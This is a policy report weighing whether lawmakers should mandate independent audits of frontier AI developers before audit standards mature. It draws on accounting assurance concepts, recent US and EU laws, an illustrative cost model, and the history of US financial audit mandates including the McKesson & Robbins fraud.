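New York City's law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes testing a hiring tool for unequal effects. City rules prescribe the calculations, mainly how often the tool selects people from each group compared with the group it selects most often, but set no passing score. The auditor reports the results and leaves readers to interpret them, so the service is much closer to agreed-upon procedures than to an examination.

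California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to disclose the extent to which "third-party evaluators" were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. It does not require the developer to hire evaluators, or evaluators to produce a public report or a conclusion. Illinois's law uses the same phrase in its transparency report requirements, which are separate from its audit clause. A laboratory that tests a model for bioweapon risks is an evaluator in this sense, but the testing alone does not make it an auditor.

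Providers of many high-risk systems carry out the European Union's "conformity assessment" themselves. Outside bodies are involved mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval. The procedure applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and not to frontier models as such, whose providers have separate duties under the EU's AI Act. A conformity assessment is therefore not proof that an independent auditor has checked a frontier developer.

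CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a "covered AI audit", a term California has reserved for registered auditors, as an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" that state law requires. The definition is circular and does not specify a level of assurance. It also seems to leave out direct tests of what a model can do, since it concerns the controls around the model. A companion bill, SB 813, covers independent verification organizations that assess the risks of AI systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. California will therefore have separate rules for people who audit controls and people who assess risks.

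### What accountants have told lawmakers

The accounting profession's statements support both sides of the dispute. In a letter to the White House about its AI Action Plan, the AICPA (2025) said that accountants would check AI systems under its existing attestation standards, with outside specialists where necessary. It kept the word "audit" for financial statements and called the AI work "assurance". It told policymakers that its standards "can easily be incorporated into a third-party assurance program by reference". If that is right, Illinois already had a usable standard, and its drafters cited the wrong one when they borrowed the name of the rules for financial audits.

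The letter was less persuasive about criteria. The AICPA suggested that accountants might use the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, after checking that it was suitable. The framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. An auditor could use it to examine whether a developer has a sensible process for deciding on a release, but it sets no threshold for how much help with a bioweapon is unacceptable.

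California's accountants were more cautious. In *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), a position paper for lawmakers, the state's professional society, CalCPA, described AI assurance as "still emerging", with standards, criteria and levels of assurance not yet settled. It warned that moving too quickly, "before frameworks are ready", could defeat the purpose. No other accounting body comes as close to the trade groups' position, but CalCPA was giving advice on timing, and it praised a phased approach to climate reporting as a model.

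CalCPA and the AICPA also had a commercial interest in the outcome. CalCPA asked lawmakers not to weaken confidence by admitting providers without comparable independence, ethics rules and oversight. Excluding those providers would have kept much of the work for accountants. The legislature instead let other auditors register under AB 1405, but licensed accountants who follow the AICPA's attestation and conduct rules automatically satisfy the law's requirements on reports and independence if they cover the required subject matter.

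Neither CPA Canada nor the AICPA presented AI assurance as fully established. In *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, CPA Canada's announcement of a joint paper with the AICPA, Melissa Robertson of CPA Canada acknowledged that many firms "are still exploring AI assurance as a service". AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026) invited comments by 30 June 2026 on proposed changes to the attestation standards for examinations and reviews. Accountants continue to use the current standards in the meantime, so a standard can be mature enough to use while it is under revision.

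### One promise and four reports

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to run a named bioweapon test on the final version of each new model at least seven days before release. The developer releases two models in a year. It tests the first as promised. It tests the second on time, but its engineers then change the model, so the released version is not the one it tested.

| Word in the law | What the outsider does | What the report could say |
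|---|---|---|
| Audit, meaning an examination of compliance | Compares version numbers, test logs and release dates, and tests the controls that should block an untested release | "Except for the second release, the company kept its testing commitment in all material respects" |
| Review, in the accountants' sense | Interviews the testing team and reads its summary of the year's tests | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company broke its commitment", if nobody mentions the late changes |
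| Attestation, in the form of agreed-upon procedures | Checks two dates and two version numbers for each model | "For the second model, the tested and released versions did not match", with no conclusion |
| Assessment, as in the FRONTIER Act | Judges whether the test, the threshold and the safeguards reduce the risk enough | "The safeguards are inadequate, because the test would miss help spread over many conversations" |

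The examiner has to decide how serious the breach is. Missing one release of two may be serious enough for an adverse conclusion, a finding that the company did not keep its commitment at all. The reviewer might miss the breach without doing anything wrong, because a review involves fewer checks. But if an engineer mentioned the late changes, the reviewer would have to pursue the matter and report it. The agreed-upon procedures would catch the mismatch only because someone put version numbers on the list of checks.

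With a promise this specific, auditors could do the examination, the review and the agreed-upon procedures now. Their reports will probably be uneven in quality in the first years because there is no agreement yet on sampling and evidence.

Now suppose the framework commits the company only to test for bioweapon risks "as appropriate". The examination and the review both fail, because the accountant has nothing firm to measure against. The agreed-upon procedures still work, because an accountant can report that the company ran one test, on an early version, five weeks before release. The assessment can also go ahead, because an assessor does not depend on the company's promises and could report the vague wording as a weakness.

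The assessor has no agreed measure of acceptable risk. Experts can still usefully judge whether a safeguard is weak, and a licensing regime could require them to explain their reasoning. But their reports would be expert opinions, and a second team might well disagree. The objection that mandates are premature is therefore strongest against adequacy assessments that end in a verdict. It has some force against compliance examinations, depending on how specific the frameworks are, and very little against a short list of factual checks.

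The lighter services also have drawbacks. Lawmakers could avoid almost every objection about standards by requiring agreed-upon procedures, but someone would have to write the list of procedures, and a developer would know in advance what the accountant would check. That encourages checkbox compliance. An examiner can investigate further when an answer looks suspicious, which is much of the reason to hire one.

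### What readers may wrongly infer

When a frontier developer passes an "audit", the report might give only limited assurance, or cover only the developer's promises that were specific enough to check. Readers may assume it means more, because most people know audits from company accounts, where a clean report means that an accountant has given reasonable assurance about the financial statements as a whole.

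The New York City term "bias audit" carries a different risk, because it suggests that someone approved a hiring tool when the auditor only measured it. An employer can truthfully announce that its tool has had a bias audit even when the published figures show that the tool selects one group far less often than another.

PCAOB's *AT Section 101* warns that readers may mistake a report for an attestation report if it looks like one, even if the accountant does not claim to have followed the attestation standards. Many AI auditors will not be accountants, so such rules will not bind them. An evaluation firm could write "in our opinion" after a week of interviews, and few readers would know that an accountant needs much more evidence to use those words.

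Clearer reports would prevent much of this. ISAE 3000 lets an auditor give separate conclusions on different parts of a subject, each at its own level of assurance. An Illinois auditor could give reasonable assurance on test dates and publication deadlines, limited assurance on the company's summaries of internal risks, and no conclusion on promises too vague to check. The Act prescribes the report's contents but not its wording, so it does not rule out such a report. The auditor would still have to answer the Act's question about substantial compliance, and a developer may prefer one simple answer to several separate conclusions.

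California's AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to identify any matters within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. Illinois does not expressly require the auditor to list what the audit left out.

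## The argument for waiting and the argument for mandating first

The case for waiting is much stronger if weak early audits do lasting harm than if they only waste money until the methods improve, which the companies above the Illinois revenue threshold could afford. The trade groups explain little in their letters about how lasting harm would happen, but researchers have described four mechanisms: lock-in, checkbox compliance, false assurance, and a thin market in which a few firms define good practice to suit their clients.

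### Lock-in

When a law requires audits before anyone has agreed how to do them, the first auditors use whatever method is available. Audit firms write that method into contracts and train staff in it, and developers organize their records around it. When a better method appears, everyone who has invested in the old one has a reason to keep it.

Suppose the first Illinois auditors accept a bioweapon test that asks a model single questions, and researchers show two years later that long conversations draw out far more dangerous help. An auditor who switched to the better test would have to retrain staff and probably raise fees. Readers could no longer compare the results with those from earlier years, and a client that had always passed might fail.

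In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argues that auditing creates the conditions for its own persistence and expansion. He also allows that auditing can add value, so its persistence is a problem only when the surviving method is poor.

Today's audit methods would be a poor choice to keep for long. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. About two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals.

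Researchers do not even agree on what a bioweapon test measures. They call the help that a model gives a person "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that RAND, a US research organisation, counts any improvement in human performance, whereas the UK's AI Safety Institute is concerned with help to people who want to cause harm. If a framework contains only a commitment to "test for uplift", the first few audits could settle which definition applies.

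Lawmakers can at least keep a poor method out of the statute by leaving the wording open. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of some general-purpose models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Act gives little guidance on what this means, and suggests that lawmakers hold back in this way because detailed rules could soon be obsolete. The Illinois Act is similarly open. But open wording does not stop a poor method from becoming habitual through contracts, software and training, which is where lock-in is most likely in Illinois.

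### Checkbox compliance

An auditor with limited time looks for evidence that is easy to check, such as a written policy, a safety committee or a signed form. Companies learn to produce that evidence, and their safety staff write documents when they could be running tests. Eventually regulators and courts may treat having the documents as compliance.

Power's *The Audit Society* describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment after the early 1980s, and calls audits "rituals of verification". *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses critics' complaints that the book focused on Britain and selected cases that already showed the effect. The book is therefore better evidence that audits can become rituals than that they usually do.

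*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) has more systematic data, from a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination issued between 1965 and 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated simply because it had structures such as a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy. The paper calls this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

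Judges deferred most when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the case depended on features of an organisation that nobody could observe directly. Both conditions could arise in frontier AI, because the people a model might harm have no part in the audit and it is hard to observe whether executives take safety seriously. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) argues that the same process is already happening in AI policy, since ambiguous laws let companies' own lawyers and consultants define compliance.

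Auditors are better placed than those judges because they can check a policy against test logs to see whether anyone followed it. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's later book, also leaves open the possibility that symbolic structures are effective under some conditions.

Waiting would not obviously prevent checkbox compliance. A mature standard could give companies a longer and more precise checklist. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who must hit a target tend to pursue it at the expense of its purpose. A developer could tune a model to pass a well-known bioweapon test as easily in 2034 as in 2028. Unannounced tests and staff interviews would do more to prevent this than a later start date.

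### False assurance

An audit can make people less safe when its readers act on false assurance. A hospital or government department, for example, might see a clean report on a model, skip its own enquiries, and adopt the model with fewer precautions, even though the report covered only the tests the company had promised.

The tests behind the report may also leave out the worst dangers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluations of AI agents, accepts that current evaluations roughly indicate what systems can do, but argues that the field overstates their precision. It cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers may test for these capabilities privately, but an auditor relying on the benchmarks in that analysis would learn nothing about them.

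The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports, from late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It looked at how the auditors checked rules on recommendation systems, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising. The auditors had followed the assurance standard ISAE 3000, but their methods were inconsistent and often lacked technical depth.

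Solarova and colleagues trace the problem partly to audit techniques designed for financial accounts. An auditor using them checks that a control exists and works at one moment, which suits a payment approval system better than an algorithm that responds differently to each user. They cite an earlier study of how TikTok explained its recommendations. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that users received an explanation would not have noticed that it was false.

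A frontier AI auditor could make a similar mistake by relying on a developer's own monitoring software. Power warns in *Auditability in the digital age* that auditing could become another app attached to the client's systems, with no independent evidence. The European reports show that following ISAE 3000 does not guarantee a thorough audit.

Goodman and Trehu, in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, call the danger "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing. They think it will happen unless the law specifies audits in more detail and more independent auditors are available. Delay would help if lawmakers used the time to meet those conditions. In the meantime, companies could still advertise voluntary audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, found that claims to have passed an audit are hard to verify without clear standards. A mandate that requires published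 reports would at least let outsiders see how little some audits cover.

### A thin market

Because there are so few frontier developers to audit, auditors depend heavily on each client. If no outside body has set benchmarks, the auditor and client set them together, and other firms copy the result. A stricter auditor loses business, and regulators may come to accept the common practice as the standard.

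Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, saw this danger in the EU's platform audits before the first reports appeared. Under EU rules, the audited platform proposes the benchmarks, and an auditor who doubts a benchmark can still pass the platform with a "positive with comments" opinion. Terzis and colleagues expected companies and auditors to develop benchmarks as they went along, and warned that platforms might choose auditors with easier benchmarks.

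They also argued that the largest accounting firms have long supported laws that require audits while resisting laws on how to conduct them. In 1868 the accountants Deloitte and Waterhouse, whose names survive in today's Deloitte and PwC, helped write a British railway law. It required a form of bookkeeping their firms specialised in, and both became major railway auditors. Small AI specialists may not correct this bias if they work as subcontractors, because they depend on the large firms for their next job.

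Solarova and colleagues later found inconsistent methods, which is compatible with this prediction. But the inconsistency does not show that any platform chose a lenient auditor, because inexperience could also have caused it.

Delay could increase the number of auditors, but probably not the number of clients. Brundage and colleagues write that in other industries, an auditor's independence typically comes into doubt once a single client provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. A firm that specializes in frontier AI might have too few possible clients to stay below that level in any year. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Rules on ownership and a different way of paying auditors would address these conflicts more directly than delaying the mandate.

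### Why a mandate might come first

The case for an early mandate starts with the NYU Stern centre's argument that a legal duty would itself bring in expertise and methods. Without a mandate, an audit firm has to guess how many developers will volunteer before it invests. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the market alone will create enough demand, since some developers do not sell to businesses and others may gain by cutting corners. They see a mandate as a safeguard in case demand falls short, but one that could burden companies without making anyone safer.

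It is uncertain how much demand a mandate would add. *Auditing of AI* (2024) notes that pressure from policymakers is only one of the forces behind the new AI audit industry. Brundage and colleagues also warn that asking auditors to do the impossible encourages them to cut corners. They want policymakers to base mandates on realistic estimates of how many good audits the field can supply.

The argument also depends on audits being repeated. In the first year, an auditor may discover that the developer's logs do not record which version of a model it tested. The developer can then fix its logging, and the auditor can check the new logs a year later. If the reports are public, outsiders can also compare how different auditors handled the same rule.

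This has begun to happen in Europe. Solarova and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of the platform audits because the law required the audits and the reports were public. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) uses the platforms' first risk assessments to propose better ways of sampling online content. Much of the best evidence against early audits therefore comes from an early mandate. The EU's rules also require auditors to justify their sampling, and platforms to document how they correct the problems auditors find. But neither study shows that later audits improved, so the gaps may be exposed every year and never closed.

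Regulators can learn from repetition too. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, recommends that regulators build up their own private tests and use them to check companies' results. But it also says that an effective approval system needs significant advances in evaluation. Learning by doing is a better argument for compliance audits than for an approval system, where the first, unreliable verdicts would decide whether a company may release a model.

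Supporters also expect disputes and failures to force clearer rules. If a developer and its auditor disagree about whether a modified model needs a new bioweapon test, a regulator or court may have to decide, and that decision will guide later audits. A scandal can push legislators to act, as supporters say happened in US financial auditing.

Edelman and colleagues' findings seriously challenge this part of the case. The judges they studied had decades of disputes in which to sharpen the law, but they became more willing to accept a company's structures as proof of compliance. Learning from failure may also be far more dangerous in frontier AI than in accounting, because the failure that prompts a better rule could be the catastrophe the audits were meant to prevent.

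Finally, waiting gives the companies that would be audited power over when mandatory audits begin. Developers control access to their models and employ many of the people who understand them. If audits become mandatory only when standards are ready, a developer can delay them by limiting researchers' access or by objecting to each draft standard. It could raise these objections in good faith, since drafts will always have real flaws. A neutral body with its own access to models could reduce this power, but lawmakers would have to create or choose one.

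Some supporters want the whole system at once, including Farley and Lansang (2025), who call for government-mandated audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight. Their proposal addresses many of the objections to a mandate alone, but it does not settle what a legislature should do if it can pass an audit requirement this year and the standards do not yet exist.

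### Boards that keep revising the methods

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that audit standards will ever be finished. It calls the current effort to write standards "actively harmful" because it produces many inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT turned text models into agents that could attempt multi-step tasks, a use that earlier audits of those models had not anticipated.

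One proposal would create a permanent, independent board to develop and keep revising audit methods, with developers, auditors, regulators and the public all taking part. It would resemble the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance when new accounting questions arise. The AI board would rely mainly on broad principles, supplemented by minimum rules and working groups for uses such as medicine. It would direct auditors to examine the finished product, how the company develops and monitors its models, and how its staff treat safety.

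The board would also expect auditors to report failures that the developer had already fixed. If an auditor found that a model gave dangerous help, the report would record the problem even if the developer then retrained the model. Otherwise a developer could use the audit as an extra round of testing, and the public would never learn how often the developer's own checks had failed.

If Manheim and colleagues are right, lawmakers who wait for a final standard will wait indefinitely. But their proposal for a standards board does not support mandating audits without one, because auditors working separately would make audits more inconsistent. The proposal fits best with a law that creates the audit duty and the board together.

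Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that a board would not by itself prevent industry from capturing the process. They want developers to take part but worry that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could let companies keep control of the standards. Brundage and colleagues would give a similar body more power. It would inspect auditors and could withdraw their credentials, and its board would include many members from outside both the AI and audit industries.

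### A timing model

A simple calculation shows which parts of the disagreement matter most. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses six quantities:

- v0 and v1 are the yearly values of immature and mature audits, after costs. A negative value means the audits do more harm than good.
- Tm and Tw are the number of years until audits mature, with a mandate now and with waiting.
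- p is the chance that a mandate locks in the immature method, and L is how many extra years the lock-in lasts.

With a mandate now, society receives v0 a year for Tm years and v1 a year after that. With waiting, it receives nothing until Tw and v1 a year from then on. If lock-in occurs, the mandate delivers v0 instead of v1 for another L years. Over a period long enough to contain all of this, mandating now wins if the following total is positive:

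v0·Tm + v1·(Tw − Tm) − p·L·(v1 − v0)

The first term is the value of the early audits, the second is the benefit of reaching maturity sooner, and the third is the expected loss from lock-in. In the table, v1 is 10, Tm is 3, p is 0.5 and L is 6 throughout, and only the value of early audits and the length of the wait vary.

| Assumption | v0 | Tw | Early audits | Earlier maturity | Lock-in | Total |
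|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early audits help, and a mandate saves three years | 2 | 6 | +6 | +30 | −24 | +12 |
| Early audits do harm, and a mandate saves three years | −1 | 6 | −3 | +30 | −33 | −6 |
| Early audits help, but a mandate saves only one year | 2 | 4 | +6 | +10 | −24 | −8 |
| Early audits do harm, and a mandate saves only one year | −1 | 4 | −3 | +10 | −33 | −26 |

The critics' case depends mostly on lock-in. Without it, all four totals would be positive, even where early audits do some harm. In the first row, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of lock-in exceeds 75 percent.

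The same formula can be rearranged as v0·(Tm + p·L) + v1·(Tw − Tm − p·L). The second term multiplies v1 by the years a mandate saves minus the years lock-in is expected to add. In the first two rows both are three years, so the value of mature audits drops out and the result depends only on whether early audits help or harm. In the last two rows the mandate saves one year and lock-in adds three, so early audits would have to be worth more than 3.3 a year to make up the difference.

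The model favours mandating first by assigning no value to the waiting period. If voluntary audits delivered 2 a year during the six years of waiting, the +12 in the first row would fall to zero. It also favours waiting by assuming that legislators will act as soon as standards mature and that a later mandate carries no risk of lock-in. Finally, it weights every year equally, although a year of audits would be worth more if dangerous capabilities arrived during it.

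### What evidence would settle the dispute

| Quantity | What those who would wait believe | What those who would mandate believe | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of early audits (v0) | Near zero or negative, because readers trust empty reports | Positive, because auditors catch broken promises | Whether auditors find known breaches, and whether customers drop their own checks after a clean report |
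| Value of mature audits (v1) | High enough to wait for | High enough to reach sooner | Whether companies with clean reports go on to have fewer serious failures |
| Years saved by a mandate (Tw − Tm) | Few, because work on standards continues anyway | Many, because paid work draws in auditors | Hiring and published methods at audit firms before and after a mandate |
| Chance and length of lock-in (p and L) | High and long, because firms build on the first method | Low or short, because repeated audits expose its faults | How long earlier mandates kept a method after a better one existed |

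Researchers could test the value of early audits before 2028 by giving several audit teams the same records, including one of a bioweapon test run on the wrong version of a model, and seeing which teams noticed the error. The exercise would also measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking. It would not show how readers respond to a clean report, so it could establish that auditors catch breaches but could not rule out false assurance.

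Mature audits may be less valuable than both sides assume. *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make the users of algorithms accountable, and that much depends on how lawmakers design the system around them. If so, two laws that take effect on the same date could have very different results because one gives auditors better access or more independence.

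The number of years a mandate saves is the hardest quantity to measure, because nobody can observe the same industry with and without the law. A burst of hiring after the Illinois Act would suggest that demand matters, but firms might have hired anyway as AI spread. Lock-in is easier to measure, since researchers can find out when a better method appeared and how long auditors took to adopt it.

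## How US financial audits became mandatory before auditing standards existed

Supporters of early AI audits often cite the history of US financial audits. In 1933, Congress began to require independent audits of companies that sold securities to the public, but accountants did not approve a general set of auditing standards until 1948. This suggests that standards can follow a mandate. However, most public companies already hired auditors before Congress acted, so this history does not show that the mandate created the auditors.

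Accounting principles govern how a company reports its finances, while auditing standards govern how an auditor checks those reports. For example, a drug wholesaler needs an accounting principle to decide whether to value its stock at cost or at the current price, and its auditor needs an auditing standard to decide whether to visit the warehouse. Accounting principles correspond to the criteria in an AI audit. Both the principles and the standards were unsettled in 1933, and *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) notes that people at the time distinguished them less clearly than they do now.

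### What Congress required in 1933 and 1934

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to the public to file financial statements certified by an independent accountant. It also made it easier for investors to sue that accountant. Previously, an investor who had no contract with the accountant had to prove fraud or gross negligence. Under the Act, an accountant who certified a misleading statement could be liable for ordinary negligence unless they showed that they had made a reasonable investigation.

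The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it decide whether companies listed on stock exchanges had to have their annual reports audited. The SEC had imposed this requirement by December 1934, according to Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*. The requirement did not apply to companies whose shares traded only outside the exchanges, or to railroads, which already had federal inspectors.

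Neither Act explained what an audit involved. In 1933 the chairman of the Senate Banking and Currency Committee asked Robert Healy, chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, whether an auditor would look beyond a company's books to the value of its assets. The FTC would administer the 1933 Act until the SEC existed, but Healy found the question hard to answer "because I do not know what they do." Four years later, as an SEC commissioner, he recalled that the agency had struggled even to find a definition of "audit".

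### Arthur Carter's testimony

The bill's drafters at first gave little thought to audits. According to Fritz, the curator of an online history of accounting standards, early drafts called for audits only if a company's filed statements seemed doubtful. By the time of the Senate hearings, the proposal was for government employees to do the audits, funded by registration fees.

Colonel Arthur Carter, managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and president of New York's society of certified public accountants (CPAs), argued that private auditors should audit companies instead of the government. He told the committee that the country had about 15,000 CPAs and that 85 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. He said accountants who had known a company for years could examine it faster and more cheaply than the government could. When Senator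 Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter answered, "Our conscience," an exchange that opens the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*.

The committee changed the bill as Carter wanted. The SEC later wrote that the senators had considered the choice at length. Wiesen, who studied the record for a commission set up by the accounting profession, disagrees. The senators repeated questions that Carter had already answered, and the chairman hurried him after less than eight pages of testimony. When Carter remarked that hundreds of government auditors would need new buildings in Washington, Senator Reynolds replied that the committee had better not pass the bill. Wiesen concludes that Congress had few specific expectations of auditors because it knew little about their work.

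The hearing is therefore a poor precedent for deliberately mandating audits before standards exist. The senators accepted Carter's assurance that a large profession was already doing the work, and they did not weigh the lack of auditing standards. Carter stood to gain from their decision, though he did warn them that an auditor could give only an opinion on a balance sheet and that investors tended to read the figures as indisputable facts.

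### The guidance that auditors already had

Auditors in 1933 had textbooks and some official guidance. Robert Montgomery's *Auditing Theory and Practice*, first published in 1912, was in its fourth edition. The Federal Reserve had issued auditing bulletins in 1917 and 1929. The 1929 bulletin, *Verification of Financial Statements*, described the audit that an unlisted company needed to support a loan.

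The New York Stock Exchange had also created its own audit mandate. From April 1932 it asked companies applying for a listing to promise annual audits, and it announced the policy publicly in January 1933. Unlike Congress, the exchange tied its mandate to a named document: it wanted the audits to be at least as extensive as those in the 1929 bulletin.

Between 1932 and 1934 the exchange corresponded with a committee of the American Institute of Accountants, one of two rival national accounting bodies. George O. May, the senior partner of Price Waterhouse, chaired the committee. The Institute published the letters in 1934 as *Audits of Corporate Accounts*, with a standard form for the auditor's report. The new form replaced "we certify" with "in our opinion" and referred to "accepted principles of accounting". It was optional but came into general use. Blough (1937), writing from within the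 SEC, said that it considerably influenced the agency's requirements for audit reports.

The correspondence affected accounting principles and the wording of reports more than how auditors gathered evidence. In 1936 the Institute issued another bulletin, *Examination of Financial Statements by Independent Public Accountants*, which again left much to the auditor's judgement. The SEC's chief accountant, William Werntz, acknowledged in 1939 that efforts to standardise accounting principles had perhaps drawn attention away from auditing. The historian Robert Chatov has argued that accountants encouraged confusion between accounting and auditing rules to keep both under private control.

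Nobody knows exactly how auditors worked in these years. The accounting historians Wiesen consulted agreed that the modern audit framework was mostly in place but that firms applied it very differently. Many firms inspected a client's inventory or wrote to its customers to confirm what they owed, but no rule required either check, and other firms did neither.

### The McKesson & Robbins fraud

In December 1938 a fraud came to light at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its 1937 accounts showed assets of more than $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. The fictitious assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million owed by customers and $75,000 in the bank. Price Waterhouse, May's firm, had certified the accounts.

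The company's president, who called himself Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. He and three brothers, all under false names, had invented a trade in crude drugs. In the final version of the scheme, McKesson supposedly bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which kept them in their own warehouses. A sales agent supposedly sold them abroad, with a private bank in Montreal handling the payments. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were all fictitious or fronts. The foreign customers were real firms that had never bought the goods.

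The American Institute of Accountants (1939) told its members in a confidential letter that Price Waterhouse's 1937 audit had taken 21,000 hours. The auditors compared lists of stock with the company's records and checked prices against invoices and trade journals, but they did not inspect the drugs themselves. They also received letters confirming how much stock the Canadian suppliers held, but the letters were forged. They suggested writing to customers to confirm their debts, but Coster asked them not to, and they decided it was unnecessary because the accounts seemed to be in excellent condition.

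The SEC held public hearings from January to April 1939 and heard 46 witnesses, including 12 accountants from other firms who testified as experts on normal practice. It concluded that the scope of the audits "substantially conformed" to what the profession then considered mandatory, but that the auditors had not been vigilant or inquisitive enough and had missed warning signs in 14 years of auditing Coster's businesses (conclusions reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases*, 1968). The SEC also found that they would have uncovered the fraud if they had regularly inspected the stock and confirmed the debts, as many other accountants did.

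Price Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could defeat a conspiracy led by a company's president. Others inferred that the auditors would have had to check every transaction. The SEC rejected both arguments. It said that if the same staff had checked every transaction, they would only have read more forged documents. Auditors needed evidence from outside the company's records.

The auditors also misdirected their time, spending about 97 percent of their hours on the genuine parts of the business. In the American Institute of Accountants' *Members' Comments on the McKesson & Robbins Case* (1939), an accountant in Georgia asked why auditors spent so much effort verifying cash and sometimes almost none verifying inventory worth many times more.

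### New rules and then standards

The council of the American Institute of Accountants adopted new rules on 9 May 1939, two weeks after the hearings ended, and the Institute's members approved a revised version in September. The text is the first item in the Institute's *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). Under the rules, auditors should attend the stock count whenever "practicable and reasonable" if stock was a material part of the accounts, and should confirm customers' debts directly with the customers if those debts were significant.

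The Institute maintained that existing methods had proved sufficient with very few exceptions, and it warned that the new work would add to clients' costs. It also doubted that the profession had enough people to attend every count on 31 December, when many companies closed their books. It encouraged companies to choose other year-ends and accepted that some auditors might have to issue qualified reports in the meantime. The rule thus took effect before the profession could apply it everywhere.

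These procedures covered two kinds of assets and did not amount to a general auditing standard. In its December 1940 report on McKesson, the SEC considered writing detailed audit steps itself but decided to leave them to the profession "until experience should prove the contrary". But from 1 March 1941, its revised Rule 2-02 required auditors to state whether the audit followed "generally accepted auditing standards applicable in the circumstances". They also had to name any normal procedure left out for a significant item and explain why.

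No one had yet adopted a list of such standards, so the SEC explained the phrase when it announced the rule. The phrase covered the procedures that skilled accountants ordinarily used and those that professional or government bodies prescribed, as long as properly trained people applied them competently. Auditors had to make a public statement about standards that existed only as a mix of custom and scattered guidance.

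That put pressure on the profession to write down its auditing standards. In 1947 the Institute's committee on auditing procedure published a tentative statement of standards, which the Institute's members approved in 1948. The standards were short and general, covering the auditor's training, independence and care, the planning of the work and the evidence needed, and the contents of the report. Detailed procedures stayed in separate documents, so the profession could revise the rule on counting inventory without reopening the standards.

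Some of this early work lasted. *AU Section 331 Inventories* (1972), a later auditing standard, still treated attendance at stock counts as a generally accepted procedure. Part of the SEC's disclosure rule also survives. The current text, as reproduced on the federal regulations website CustomsMobile, requires auditors to name the professional standards they followed and any necessary procedures they omitted.

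### Did the mandate build the profession?

The profession was well established before Congress acted. New York passed the first state law licensing CPAs in 1896, and other states followed. Bourveau and colleagues searched the annual reports of 1,528 public companies for auditors' statements and found that fewer than 30 percent had an audit in 1900 and about 80 percent did in 1933. These findings are consistent with Carter's figure for the New York Stock Exchange and with earlier work by the economist George Benston, who examined 333 of the exchange's companies for 1926 and 508 for 1934.

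The share of audited companies kept rising after 1934, but much of the increase followed the earlier trend. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that the mandate added at most eight percentage points. The difference they found between companies covered by the mandate and those outside it was small and not statistically significant. They also found that companies forced by the law to hire an auditor had no significant improvement in market value, or in how easily investors could trade their shares, compared with companies that already had one.

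| What changed | Evidence | How far it points to the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| More companies had audits | About 80 percent in 1933 | Slightly, since the share had risen for decades |
| The profession grew | From about 15,000 CPAs in 1933 to more than 19,000 in 1940 | Unclear, since the number of CPAs per public company did not rise significantly beyond its earlier trend |
| Audit reports became longer | About 49 percent more words after 1934 | Weakly, since companies outside the mandate saw similar changes |
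| Audit reports became more alike | A strong increase around 1934 and another after 1938 | Partly, since the trend began before the SEC, but the second rise followed its McKesson hearings |

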